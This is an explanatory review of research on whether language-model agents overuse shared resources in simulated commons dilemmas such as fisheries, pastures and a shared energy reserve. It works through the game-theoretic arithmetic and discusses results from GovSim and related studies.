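# Do language-model agents overuse shared resources in simulated commons dilemmas?

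## What a commons dilemma is, and what would count as selfish

A common-pool resource is a stock that many users can draw on, where each withdrawal leaves less for the others. The usual examples are fisheries, rivers, pastures and groundwater basins, but a shared battery is one too. Users of such resources often face a commons dilemma, in which each user gains by taking more, but all of them end up worse off if everyone does. Economists and political scientists have studied this situation for more than half a century. More recently, computer scientists have begun studying it with language-model agents, which are simulated actors whose decisions are generated by a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers let several agents choose how much to take from one simulated stock, usually over many rounds, and record what happens to the stock.

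Restraint means that an agent takes less than would benefit it most at that moment, in order to spare the resource or the other users. Overuse means that the agents together take more than the resource can replace. The term describes only the amount taken, and several different motives or mistakes can lead to it.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the best-known prediction about shared resources in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Hardin imagined a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal to a pasture open to all. The herdsman would keep all the proceeds from the animal, while all the herdsmen would share the damage from overgrazing. Each herdsman therefore gains by adding one animal after another. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. In a later encyclopedia article, Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin narrowed the claim, saying that ruin is the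 inevitable end of an "unmanaged" commons.

Many communities do manage shared resources successfully. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and colleagues compared case studies of fisheries and irrigation systems from around the world. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much, and 18 of the 25 irrigation systems run by farmers performed well. Users who had organised themselves decided who could use the resource and how to divide it, monitored one another, and penalised those who broke the rules. Ostrom also found that the pessimistic prediction of overuse holds up fairly well in laboratory experiments where people do not know one another and cannot talk. Letting them talk reduces overharvesting.

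### A worked example with four players

The arithmetic of the dilemma is easiest to follow in a game without a future. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, had people play such a game in groups of four, and Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, later put nearly the same game to language models. In the version for models, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool. Every token is worth 2.3 units minus 0.025 times the number of tokens the whole group takes. If a player takes x tokens and the group takes X in total, the player earns

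x × (2.3 − 0.025X).

Together, the four players earn X × (2.3 − 0.025X), which is largest at X = 46, or 11.5 tokens each. Each token is then worth 1.15, and each player earns about 13.2. Economists call this the social optimum, the set of choices that gives the group the largest total payoff.

If one player takes one more token, that token brings in about 1.13. The player's other 11.5 tokens each lose 0.025 in value, or about 0.29 in total, so the player's net gain is about 0.84. The other three players together lose about 0.86. As in the herdsman's calculation, the player who takes more clearly gains, while the group as a whole loses very slightly.

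A player can earn still more by taking more than one extra token. The most profitable choice is always 46 tokens minus half of what the other three take together. If the others stay at 11.5 each, that comes to 28.75 tokens, which earns the player about 20.7 and reduces each of the others' earnings to about 8.3. The others have the same incentive to take more. If all four take 18.4 tokens, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and each player earns about 8.5, over a third less than at the optimum.

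| Situation | Tokens taken | Group total | Value of one token | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 11.5 each | 46 | 1.15 | 13.2 each |
| One defector | 28.75 by one, 11.5 by the others | 63.25 | 0.72 | 20.7 for the defector, 8.3 for each of the others |
| Nash equilibrium | 18.4 each | 73.6 | 0.46 | 8.5 each |
| Pool worth nothing | 23 each | 92 | 0 | 0 each |

When one player defects, the players who hold back earn slightly less than they would if all four played the equilibrium, even though the equilibrium is a bad outcome for the group.

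An experimenter who records only a player's choice cannot infer the player's motive, because the choice also depends on what the player expects the others to do. A selfish player may choose the 11 or 12 tokens associated with a cooperator rather than the 18 or more associated with an egoist. For example, if a selfish player expects the other three to take 23 tokens each, 69 in all, the most profitable reply is 46 − 34.5 = 11.5, exactly the cooperative number. That player is not showing restraint in the sense defined above, but responding to the large amount the others are expected to take.

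### A stock that grows back

In the experiment with people, Montero-Porras and colleagues refilled the pool after every round, so what people took in one round did not reduce what was available in the next. In a real fishery, catching fish now can leave fewer to catch later, and most of the interesting difficulties come from this.

The standard description of a renewable stock is logistic regrowth. If S is the current stock, K the most the environment can hold, and r the growth rate, the stock adds

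rS(1 − S/K)

in each round. An empty lake produces no fish because there are no parents. A full lake adds none either, because there is no room or food for more. Growth is fastest halfway between, at S = K/2, where it equals rK/4. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest amount that users can take every round without the stock shrinking.

For example, a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, with r = 0.4, adds 10 tonnes a year when it has 50 tonnes, but only 6.4 when it has 20 or 80. If the fishers start at 50 tonnes and catch 10 a year, they can go on forever. If they catch 11, the stock shrinks slowly at first, and someone who judged the plan by its first five years would think it nearly harmless. After ten years the lake still holds about 39 tonnes. But each lost tonne lowers the next year's growth, so the decline speeds up. After 21 years about one tonne remains, and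 the following year the fishers can no longer catch 11 tonnes.

Whether a user cares what happens in year 22 depends on how much they value future payoffs. Economists express this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply a payoff for each round of delay. With a discount factor of 0.95, a tonne of fish ten years from now is worth about 0.60 of a tonne today, and with 0.90 it is worth about 0.35.

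An owner who has the lake to themselves and cares only about their own catch could, among other plans, take 10 tonnes every year, or wait for this year's growth and then take all 60 tonnes at once. The steady catch is worth 200 tonnes in today's terms at a discount factor of 0.95 and 100 tonnes at 0.90, both more than 60. Emptying the lake is the better of the two plans only when the discount factor is below about 0.83. An owner who conserves the lake for this reason is more patient than one who empties it, but no kinder.

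Sharing the lake makes conservation harder but not impossible. Suppose four fishers each take 2.5 tonnes a year and nothing limits a single boat's catch. One fisher could instead take the remaining 52.5 tonnes this year, leaving the lake empty. Continuing to take 2.5 tonnes a year is better for that fisher only if the discount factor is above about 0.95, a much stricter requirement than the sole owner's. Smaller, repeated cheating is even harder to deter because it benefits the cheater unless the others notice and respond. The exact threshold depends on the resource, on how much one user can take and on how the others react. Regardless of these details, even a purely selfish agent with long-term aims has to limit what it takes, as *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) argues about its fishing simulation, GovSim.

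*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) calculates how four users, each concerned only with their own electricity supply, would draw on a shared energy reserve that regrows by the logistic rule. The users' combined needs exceeded the reserve's peak regrowth. They were equally selfish in both runs, but at a discount factor of 0.95 they kept the reserve at or above the level where it regrows fastest, while at 0.90 they drained it. The calculation finds only an approximate equilibrium among fairly simple strategies, so these two values can't be assumed to hold outside that model.

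The inference also fails in the other direction, since a resource can disappear without any rivalry over it. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper derives conditions under which a sole owner earns most by harvesting a stock to extinction. This can happen when the owner is impatient, with a discount rate above the species' growth potential (a high discount rate means a low discount factor), and the initial stock is small enough. If the population dies out below some minimum size, extinction is most profitable at any discount rate, provided the initial stock is small enough.

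### Three explanations of overuse

An empty lake at the end of a simulation is therefore consistent with at least three explanations of why the agents emptied it, and researchers need evidence about language models that distinguishes between them.

One possible explanation for overuse is that the agent has selfish aims, meaning that it understands the consequences of its choices well enough but gives little or no weight to what happens to the others. In the token game, selfishness can vary by degree. If each player counts a unit earned by someone else as worth half a unit of their own, the equilibrium falls from 18.4 tokens each to about 14.2, and if they count the two equally, it falls to 11.5. For a language model, "aim" means whatever its choices consistently serve, which may be just the goal the experimenter wrote into the prompt. Montero-Porras and colleagues measured how the probabilities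 of a model's answers shifted, and they decline to describe these shifts as preferences or intentions.

Another possible explanation is short-sighted planning, which harms the agent's own prospects along with everyone else's. The agent may give later rounds too little weight, or it may weigh them properly but forecast wrongly, for instance by assuming that a half-depleted lake recovers as quickly as before. Better arithmetic would correct only the second fault. Researchers can test for selfishness by giving one agent the whole resource. If it still runs the stock down against its own stated long-term goal, selfishness towards others cannot be the reason, because there are no other users to exploit.

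Concern for others and patience can vary separately in people. In *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) combined laboratory experiments with field data on fishermen who lived mainly from open-access fishing grounds. They note that overfishing lowers the yield both for others and for the person who overfishes. They found that cooperativeness and impatience were distinct traits, each related to how much a fisherman conserved the resource. A language model may not have stable traits of this kind, but if the two can vary separately in fishermen, a researcher has no reason to treat them as one trait in a simulated fisher.

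The remaining account is failed coordination, in which the agents would all prefer that everyone hold back but fail to achieve it. In the lake example, suppose the discount factor is 0.97. If the other three fishers keep to 2.5 tonnes a year, holding back is worth about 83 tonnes in today's terms, compared with 52.5 tonnes for a grab. If the other three are about to empty the lake, a fisher who holds back gets 2.5 tonnes this year and nothing afterwards, so joining the rush is better. Fishers with the same aims and foresight will therefore conserve or overfish depending on what they expect the others to do, and a promise, a rule or a visible record of past catches could change that expectation.

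This explanation fits the one-round token game less well. The game has a single equilibrium, and a player who cares only about their own earnings would gain by breaking an agreement to take 11.5. Talk can sustain such an agreement only if some of the players care about the others or about keeping their word.

In practice the three accounts overlap, and the obvious tests of one can also affect another. Letting agents talk may solve a coordination problem, but one agent may also use the conversation to explain regrowth to the others, which corrects a planning mistake. Telling every agent the sustainable catch corrects their forecasts, but it also suggests a figure they can all settle on. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, a partial understanding of regrowth and a failure to coordinate could each have produced the depletion they recorded.

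### One round of a simulation

A language-model agent takes part in such a game by exchanging text with a simulation program. At the start of each round, the program sends the model a prompt, which typically contains the agent's role, the rules and the current state of the resource. The program then extracts the chosen quantity from the model's reply, adds up all the agents' withdrawals and calculates the new stock. Usually, the only information the model has from earlier rounds is what the program copies into the new prompt.

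A game can consist of a single prompt and reply. In the token game, Montero-Porras and colleagues told the model it was a participant in a behavioural experiment and asked for the choice it most preferred. The prompt gave the rules and a small table of what the group earns at totals from 20 to 120 tokens. The model replied with one number and no explanation.

Agents have more to decide in the energy simulation, where they play households or similar users that produce electricity by day and need it at night. Their standing instruction is to keep their own supply going for as long as the run lasts. Each round, the agent also receives a list of figures, which in a typical opening round includes its daytime surplus (7.25 kilowatt-hours), its demand for the coming night (10), the charge in its private battery (2.5), the energy in the shared reserve (30, out of a possible 60) and the expected inflow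 (about 9.2). Along with a brief justification, it returns four quantities in a structured record: how much surplus to store privately, how much to give to the reserve, how much to request from the reserve at night, and how much of its own demand to switch off.

What researchers leave out of a prompt affects the result as much as what they include. In the energy simulation, the agents could not communicate, had no record of how much each had taken, and did not know when the run would end. They had a forecast of the next inflow but not the level at which the reserve regrows fastest. Each agent therefore had to work out for itself how much the group could safely take, and could not arrange with the others to take only that amount. The justification an agent gives for its numbers is also model output, so it may suggest how the agent arrived at them but does not prove it.

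Simulations of shared resources are much older than language models. In a rule-based agent-based model, many simulated actors interact, and each makes decisions using formulas written by the designer. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of model procedural. In its irrigation study, for example, a farmer whose last harvest fell below subsistence waters one more field if savings allow it. A generative agent-based model keeps the simulated river, fish and crops as ordinary program code and replaces only the decision formula with a language model. The language model receives a description of the farmer's situation and returns the number of fields to water.

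This replacement makes the three explanations hard to tell apart. In a rule-based model, the designer sets how far ahead a farmer looks and whose income counts, and anyone can check these settings in the code. A generative model has no line of code that specifies them, so researchers have to infer aims and foresight from behaviour, by changing one part of the prompt or one rule of the group at a time and measuring how withdrawals change.

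## Fishing, grazing and pollution: do groups of agents keep the resource alive?

Much of the evidence on language-model agents and shared resources comes from GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues released in 2024, and from variants that other researchers have built on it. In the standard version, five agents, usually copies of one model, share a resource for up to twelve months. Each month, the agents first choose privately how much to take. The program then carries out all five choices at once and reveals who took what, after which the agents talk freely in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining stock doubles, up to a maximum of 100 units. If the stock falls below 5 units, it has collapsed, and nobody can take anything more.

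Piatti and colleagues applied this arithmetic to three scenarios. In the fishery, the agents catch fish from a lake. In the pasture, they are shepherds who decide how many sheep to graze on 100 hectares of grass, and each sheep eats one hectare a month. In the pollution scenario, they own factories on a shared river, and each pallet of widgets they make pollutes 1% of the water. All five agents receive the same instructions, which are worded to avoid encouraging either cooperation or greed.

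### The arithmetic of the lake

A full lake holds 100 tonnes of fish. If each of the five fishers catches 10 tonnes a month, half the fish remain and double to 100 by the next month, so the group can continue all year. If each catches 12, only 40 tonnes remain, and the lake recovers to 80. The next catch of 60 leaves 20, which become 40. In the third month the fishers try to catch 60 tonnes again and empty the lake. Each has caught 32 tonnes, compared with 120 over a year at 10 tonnes a month. At 11 tonnes each, the lake lasts just one month longer.

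Under the doubling rule, the fishers can recover from a single mistake. If they catch 12 tonnes each in the first month, they can restore the lake completely by catching 6 tonnes each in the second.

Selfish fishers with long-term aims have a reason to hold back here too. If the other four each keep to 10 tonnes a month, the fifth can take the remaining 60 at once or go on taking 10 a month. If future catches count as much as present ones, taking all 60 yields more only when five or fewer months remain. Agents that keep the lake alive for a year are therefore not necessarily generous. To judge whether they are, we would need to calculate how selfish agents would play, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did for their energy reserve.

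GovSim measures survival time, which is the number of months the stock lasts, and survival rate, which is the share of runs that reach month twelve. Total gain is what an agent collects over the whole run. Inequality is the Gini coefficient of those gains, which is zero when everyone gets the same. Over-usage is the share of individual catches above the sustainable limit.

The over-usage rate can mislead because it counts excessive catches without measuring their size, and one enormous catch can do more harm than several that are slightly too big. Groups of Llama-3-8B agents emptied the resource in the first month of every run, but only 20% of their catches counted as over-usage. Qwen-110B groups lasted four and a half months on average, with a rate of 47%.

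### The first results, from 2024

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, with five runs in each of the three scenarios. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource alive for the full year in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude-3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Eight others, including GPT-3.5, Llama-3-70B and Claude-3 Sonnet, never did, and most of their groups used up the resource in the first month. These models are all old now, and their scores are useful mainly as a baseline.

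The first harvest comes before the first discussion, so a group that empties the lake in month one has had no chance to make an agreement. The possible causes that remain are greed, poor forecasting, or pessimism about what the other four agents will do.

Groups did better in the fishery than in the other two scenarios. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier to reason about because an agent has to track only the fish, while a shepherd must relate sheep to grass. The incentives are identical in all three scenarios, so if they are right, at least part of the difference comes from planning.

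Another experiment tested whether a selfish newcomer would disrupt a cooperating group. Four GPT-4o agents played for three months, then a fifth joined, prompted to maximise its own profit without concern for the others. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the gains became much less equal. Some groups still managed to cooperate with the newcomer. In one run it took a very large catch in month four, but after the others talked to it, it fished at close to their level.

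### Discussion, forecasting and "What if everybody does that?"

When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion phase for the four models with the highest survival rates, overuse rose by 22%. In most of the conversations they examined, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. GPT-4-turbo classified 54% of the agents' remarks as negotiation, 45% as information, and 1% as excuses or punishment.

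Like any test that lets agents talk, this one can't separate failed coordination from poor forecasting. Piatti and colleagues also tested the underlying skills separately, with 150 generated problems for each of four tasks. A model had to:

- predict how the stock changes under the rules
- choose a sustainable catch on its own, without any discussion
- calculate the sustainable limit on the assumption that everyone takes the same amount
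- calculate that limit without the assumption, by forming its own view of what the others will take

Models that scored higher on the tasks also kept the resource alive longer. The second task predicted survival time best, accounting for 92% of the variation between models, and the first predicted it worst, at 69%. Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models failed because they could not think through the long-term effects of their catches on the group.

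The correlation alone doesn't support that conclusion, because stronger models tend to be better at most things, including arithmetic, following instructions and negotiating, and any of these could account for longer survival. In the same tests, no model on its own chose a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time. The models that did well in groups were therefore getting something from the conversation that they usually failed to produce alone, whether it was a sustainable number or some confidence that the others would stick to it.

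The best-known intervention in GovSim is universalization, named after the idea in moral philosophy of judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory to warn it that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, which the researchers supplied. With this sentence, groups survived four months longer on average and each agent collected 29 more units.

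The experiment shows that the whole sentence helps, but not whether moral reasoning is the cause, because the sentence also gives every agent the sustainable limit, which could help by itself. To find out whether the moral question helps, someone would have to test the question and the limit separately.

### A replication, and a house full of trash

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with eight of the original models, running each set-up three times. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o kept the fishery going for all twelve months in every run, and the other six models never did, in line with the original fishery results. Of four newer models, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded, but GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen models did not.

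The GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o agents both had perfect survival rates, but they fished quite differently. The GPT-4-turbo agents each caught exactly 120 tonnes over the year without a single excessive catch, which means they took 10 tonnes every month, including the last. In month twelve they could have emptied the lake and taken 10 tonnes more apiece without losing any future catch. Either they didn't know that the run was ending or they held back anyway. The GPT-4o agents caught only about 71 tonnes each, leaving a good deal of fish they could have taken without harming the stock.

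The universalization sentence again made a large difference. GPT-4o-mini went from emptying the lake in the first month to surviving all twelve. Its agents caught exactly 120 tonnes each over the year, evidently by taking the amount named in the sentence every month. GPT-3.5 and both Llama-3 models also lasted the year when given the sentence. Two Llama-2 models still emptied the lake immediately, even with the number in the prompt.

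Curvo and colleagues then tested a different scenario with the same mathematics. The agents shared a house in which trash piled up, and each had to spend time and effort removing it before the house became unlivable. Of the 11 models tested in both settings, 3 survived every run in the fishery and 8 survived every run in the house. Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o-mini all failed in the fishery but succeeded in the house.

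This difference is hard to explain if a model has a fixed level of selfishness or foresight. Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They also noticed that agents in the house discussed taking turns, as people do with chores, while agents at the lake never did. Another possibility is that agents may simply do a lot of whatever their role involves, which would ruin a lake and keep a house clean even if they never considered the future or the other agents.

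In mixed groups, an agent that overfishes can quickly change course. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it took too much in the first month, and the others pointed this out in the discussion. It then agreed to a sustainable limit, and the DeepSeek-V3 agents fished below their share when the lake needed to recover. These groups survived every run. Groups with two GPT-4o-mini agents survived only one run in three, and with three or four, the fish were usually gone after a month. That the single agent stopped overfishing after one friendly message suggests it was mistaken about the sustainable catch, or had no agreement to follow before the discussion, rather than firmly committed to taking as much as possible.

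### Scores since then

The standard game is now easy for at least some families of newer models. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) ran GovSim with four agents as a baseline for a study of uncooperative behaviour. With GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, both small, cheap models, the resource survived in every baseline run and no agent exceeded the limit. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did less well, and larger size did not guarantee success.

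Other versions remain hard. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, simulated five fishers who each need 7 units a month. A fisher who catches less draws on savings and drops out for good once these run out. A full lake can supply 50 units a month, more than the 35 the group needs. Rehm ran eight models from the Claude 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 and Mistral families. When the agents could talk but not pass laws, nearly three quarters of the groups reached month twelve, but in some of these at least one fisher had starved by then.

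Rehm also tested a lake whose capacity fell to 65 units during the run. The total supply could still meet the total need, but only if the fishers saved some of the early surplus. Just 5% of these runs ended without starvation. The task requires saving as well as restraint, so a group that can sustain a lake of constant capacity may still fail.

Agents also struggle to preserve the resource when they cannot communicate. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, removed all communication and ran 50 games in each scenario with Qwen3.5-35B. Their survival score appears to be the percentage of the twelve months that the stock lasted, since a method that emptied it at once scored 8.3%, or one month in twelve. Agents with an ordinary reasoning prompt scored 46.5% in the fishery, 21.3% in the pasture and 11.7% in the pollution scenario.

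| Source | Models | Version of the game | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | GPT-4o, the best of fifteen | Five agents, three scenarios | 53% of runs |
| Curvo and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | Five agents, fishery only | 100% of runs for each |
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini | Four agents | 100% of runs for each |
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | Llama-3.1-405B, Mistral-Large, Llama-3.3-70B | Four agents | 80%, 33% and 20% of runs |
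| Rehm | Eight models together | Five agents who can starve, ample fish | 72.5% of runs, or 52.5% with nobody starving |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B | Five agents who cannot talk, three scenarios | 26.5% of months |

The rows differ in too many ways to form a single ranking, but they show that language models can now do better in this game than the "below 54%" reported in 2024, and that changing the rules can make them fail again.

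Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. Yuan and colleagues raised average survival from 26.5% to 85.2% by having each agent reason in a fixed order, with the same model and no communication between agents. Each agent first asks whether the roles already divide up the work, then whether the group must share out the resource, and then works out a division for everyone and takes its own part. When Yuan and colleagues removed the first question, survival fell to 58.1%. The agents still divided the stock among themselves, but they divided all of it instead of just the half that the lake could replace.

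Other prompts asked the agents to predict what the rest of the group would do. With one of these methods, survival dropped to 16.4%, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the kind of rush described in the previous section. But two other prediction methods did better than the ordinary prompt.

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added lines to the prompt describing how the fishers related to one another, such as friendly or hostile, or trusting or distrustful. For groups of three GPT-4.1 agents, changing the relations from wholly negative to wholly positive raised a combined sustainability score by about 80 points out of 100. Describing all relations as neutral usually lowered the score compared with saying nothing about them. The lake, the fish and the model were the same throughout, so survival rates depend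 on the prompt as well as the model.

The perfect scores are also hard to interpret because recent models may have seen the problem in training. Piatti and colleagues published GovSim's code and prompts in 2024, and Hardin's overgrazed pasture is much older and far better known. When a recent model's agents settle on 10 tonnes each, they may have worked out the regrowth, or they may have recognised a familiar puzzle in which the right answer is to take less. The simulation reliably records whether the stock lasted and how much each agent got, but those records can't distinguish the two explanations. Agents that relied on recognising the puzzle might behave differently with a resource that doesn't resemble a textbook example.

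### Cows instead of fish

*MASTOC-LLM* (Tuoti, 2026) simulates grazing on a shared grassland, extending an older rule-based simulation of the tragedy of the commons. Three agents, which differ from one another, each manage a herd. In every round, each agent sees the state of the grass, the size of its own herd and what the others have been doing, then decides whether to add cows, remove some or leave the herd as it is. Tuoti can also give the agents a memory of recent rounds and let them send each other short messages.

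In GovSim, an agent chooses a new catch every month. Here, a cow keeps eating until the agent that added it removes it, so an agent that has added too many may do further damage by doing nothing.

Tuoti built the model to see whether agents would develop the kind of self-government Ostrom described, including penalties that grow with repeated offences. Preliminary runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and a version of DeepSeek R1 instead produced four recurring patterns of collapse, which Tuoti calls Cooperative Paralysis, Defection Cascade, Overshoot-Panic and Hybrid Architecture Failure. The timing of these collapses depended on how much the agents remembered, whether they could communicate and how the developer had trained the underlying model.

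The public description lists these names without defining them, and CoMSES, the model library that hosts the code, has not reviewed it. The middle two suggest, respectively, that one agent's overgrazing sets off the others and that the herds outgrow the grass before the owners react, too late and too strongly. The first suggests excessive caution, with agents so reluctant to act that the group fails. If later runs confirm this, a collapse would not by itself be evidence that the agents took too much, and a researcher would need to look at their individual decisions before attributing it to greed.

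### A game without a future

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, used a much simpler game, in which the players have no regrowing stock to forecast. Ten players share a pool of 100 tokens, and each takes between 0 and 10. The experimenters triple whatever is left and divide it equally. If a player takes x tokens and the group takes X in total, the player earns

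x + 3 × (100 − X)/10.

Each token a player takes earns them 1 but reduces their share of the remainder by 0.3, a net gain of 0.7 whatever the others do. The only equilibrium is therefore for everyone to take 10, which leaves each player with 10. If nobody took anything, each would earn 30. If only one player took 10, that player would earn 37 and the others 27 each.

Kumar and colleagues had 41 open-weight models play this game over five rounds. The models came close to the group's best outcome in only 0.5% of cases. Across the study's six games, larger models were slightly more cooperative. A tenfold increase in size moved play toward the group's optimum by only about 0.06, on a scale where 0 is that optimum and 1 is the selfish equilibrium.

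The 0.5% figure is less bad than it sounds, because the optimum here is to take nothing. A player who took 3 of a possible 10 tokens would give up a good deal for the group and still miss the optimum.

Even so, this game rules out some explanations that GovSim leaves open. An agent can't fail at it by misjudging how fast fish breed. Trusting the others also gives a selfish player no reason to take less, since taking the maximum earns the most whatever they do. Another game in the study isolates coordination. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort in the group, minus their own. If everyone chooses 10, nobody gains by changing, so even a selfish player who trusts the others will choose 10. The models came close to the best outcome in this game 64% of the time.

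These models appear able to coordinate when a game requires nothing more, but less able to hold back when doing so reduces their own payoff. However, differences between the prompts weaken this comparison. In the effort game, the models read in the instructions that the best outcome for everyone is for all players to choose 10. In the token game, they read that over-extraction depletes the pool, but not that the group does best when everyone takes nothing.

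## Selfish or short-sighted? An experiment with a computed optimum

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how selfish users would draw on a shared energy reserve, then compared this with how language-model agents drew on it under the same physical rules.

Each run lasts 24 rounds and has four agents, all copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3). Each agent needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night. Even if it stores its whole daytime surplus of 7.25 kWh in its private battery, it is 2.75 kWh short, so the four together lack 11 kWh a night. They can request energy from a shared reserve, which starts half full, at 30 kWh. When the requests exceed what the reserve holds, each agent receives the same fraction of its request. An agent can also switch off up to 3 kWh of its demand. Whatever it still lacks comes from the utility grid, at a price described in the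 prompt as expensive.

The main experiment varied only the regrowth rate. The reserve could replace at most 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh in one round, so the nightly shortfall of 11 kWh was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times peak replacement. The reserve can cover the shortfall for the whole run at the two lower ratios, but at the two higher ones, agents that always draw the full shortfall will eventually drain it. Each model played ten runs at each ratio.

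Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured depletion with what they call the reserve gap. Every night, they compared the reserve with half its current capacity, the level at which it regrows fastest. A reserve at or above that level scores 0, one that is a quarter below it scores 0.25, and an empty one scores 1. The reserve gap is the average of these scores over the run. If S is the reserve at the end of a night and M is half its capacity, then

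reserve gap = average over 24 nights of max(0, M − S)/M.

| Model | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

For each model, all ten runs at 1.1 had a larger gap than any of the ten at 1.0. At 1.2, the agents practically emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. Grok's agents first did so in round 14 on average, Gemini's in round 17 and GPT's in round 20. Most of the cost came in the second half of the run, when at least 93% of the grid electricity was bought. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the overuse self-defeating because the agents who drained the reserve also paid for that electricity.

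### How little restraint was needed

At a ratio of 1.1, the four agents were short 11 kWh a night and the reserve could replace 10. They could have kept it at its most productive level by taking 1 kWh less in total, or 0.25 kWh each (2.5% of an agent's nightly demand). At 1.2, they needed to take 1.83 kWh less, or about 0.46 kWh each. Accounting for wear raises the necessary saving to roughly a third of a kilowatt-hour each at 1.1 and half of one at 1.2, because every withdrawal slightly reduces the reserve's capacity and therefore its regrowth.

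Restraint would have left the group better off even within 24 rounds. At 1.2, agents that always request everything they lack empty the reserve in round 14. By the end of the run, the group has had to switch off about 112 kWh of demand or buy that energy from the grid. If each agent had saved half a kilowatt-hour per night, the group would have given up less than 50 kWh.

The agents drained the reserve to serve demand they could have done without. Each agent's demand at night is 10 kWh, of which 7 are fixed and 3 are flexible, meaning the agent can switch them off. The daytime surplus of 7.25 kWh already covers the fixed part.

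One agent could have made the whole saving alone. At 1.1, allowing for wear, it would have had to switch off about 1.3 kWh a night while the other three took everything they lacked. In the lake example from the first section, a fisher who expects the others to empty the lake may as well take as much as possible too. That reasoning is weaker here because an agent can request only what it lacks that night, so the others can't empty a healthy reserve all at once. The agents would still have had to agree on who should make the sacrifice, and they had no way to discuss it.

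### Patient users, impatient users and a planner

The study compares the agents with two calculated benchmarks. In one, a planner chooses a single policy for all four users to give the group the best service over time. In the other, each user considers only its own service, taking the others' behaviour as given. Both count a kilowatt-hour bought from the grid as a loss of 1 and a kilowatt-hour switched off as a loss of 0.5, and neither gives a full reserve any value in itself.

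A policy in these calculations consists of three fixed fractions, which set how much a user contributes to the reserve, switches off and requests. To find how self-interested users would behave, the program starts with a few candidate policies and works out a stable mixture of them. It then searches for a policy that would give a single user a better result while the others follow that mixture, adds it to the candidates and works out a new mixture. The search stops when the best policy it can find would improve a user's result by no more than about 5%.

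The self-interested users conserve the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95 but drain it at 0.90 (see the first section), while the planner conserves it at both. At 0.90, the self-interested users' reserve gaps are close to Grok's, at 0.356 versus 0.355 for a ratio of 1.1 and 0.582 versus 0.576 for a ratio of 1.2. GPT's results fall between those of self-interested users with discount factors of 0.91 and 0.92, and Gemini's fall between those with 0.90 and 0.91.

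From this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that self-interest alone did not cause the depletion, since patient self-interested users would have avoided it. In the benchmark, depletion requires both selfishness and impatience. The planner at 0.90 is as impatient as the users who drain the reserve, but it avoids depletion because it counts the losses of all four.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say the agents behaved "like impatient optimisers", but decline to infer that a model has an internal discount factor. Their caution is justified, because a much cruder description fits Grok at least as well: an agent that stores its whole surplus, switches nothing off while the reserve lasts, and each night requests whatever it still lacks. This agent neither looks ahead nor optimises anything. Under the published equations, a group of four such agents has almost exactly Grok's reserve gaps.

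An additional experiment distinguishes between the two descriptions. The reserve regrew faster in this experiment, but the nightly shortfall rose to 16.2 kWh, which kept the ratio at 1.2.

| Who draws on the reserve | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 1.2, faster regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 |
| Self-interested users, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested users, discount factor 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |
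| Planner, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.021 |
| Agents that always request all they lack | 0.355 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

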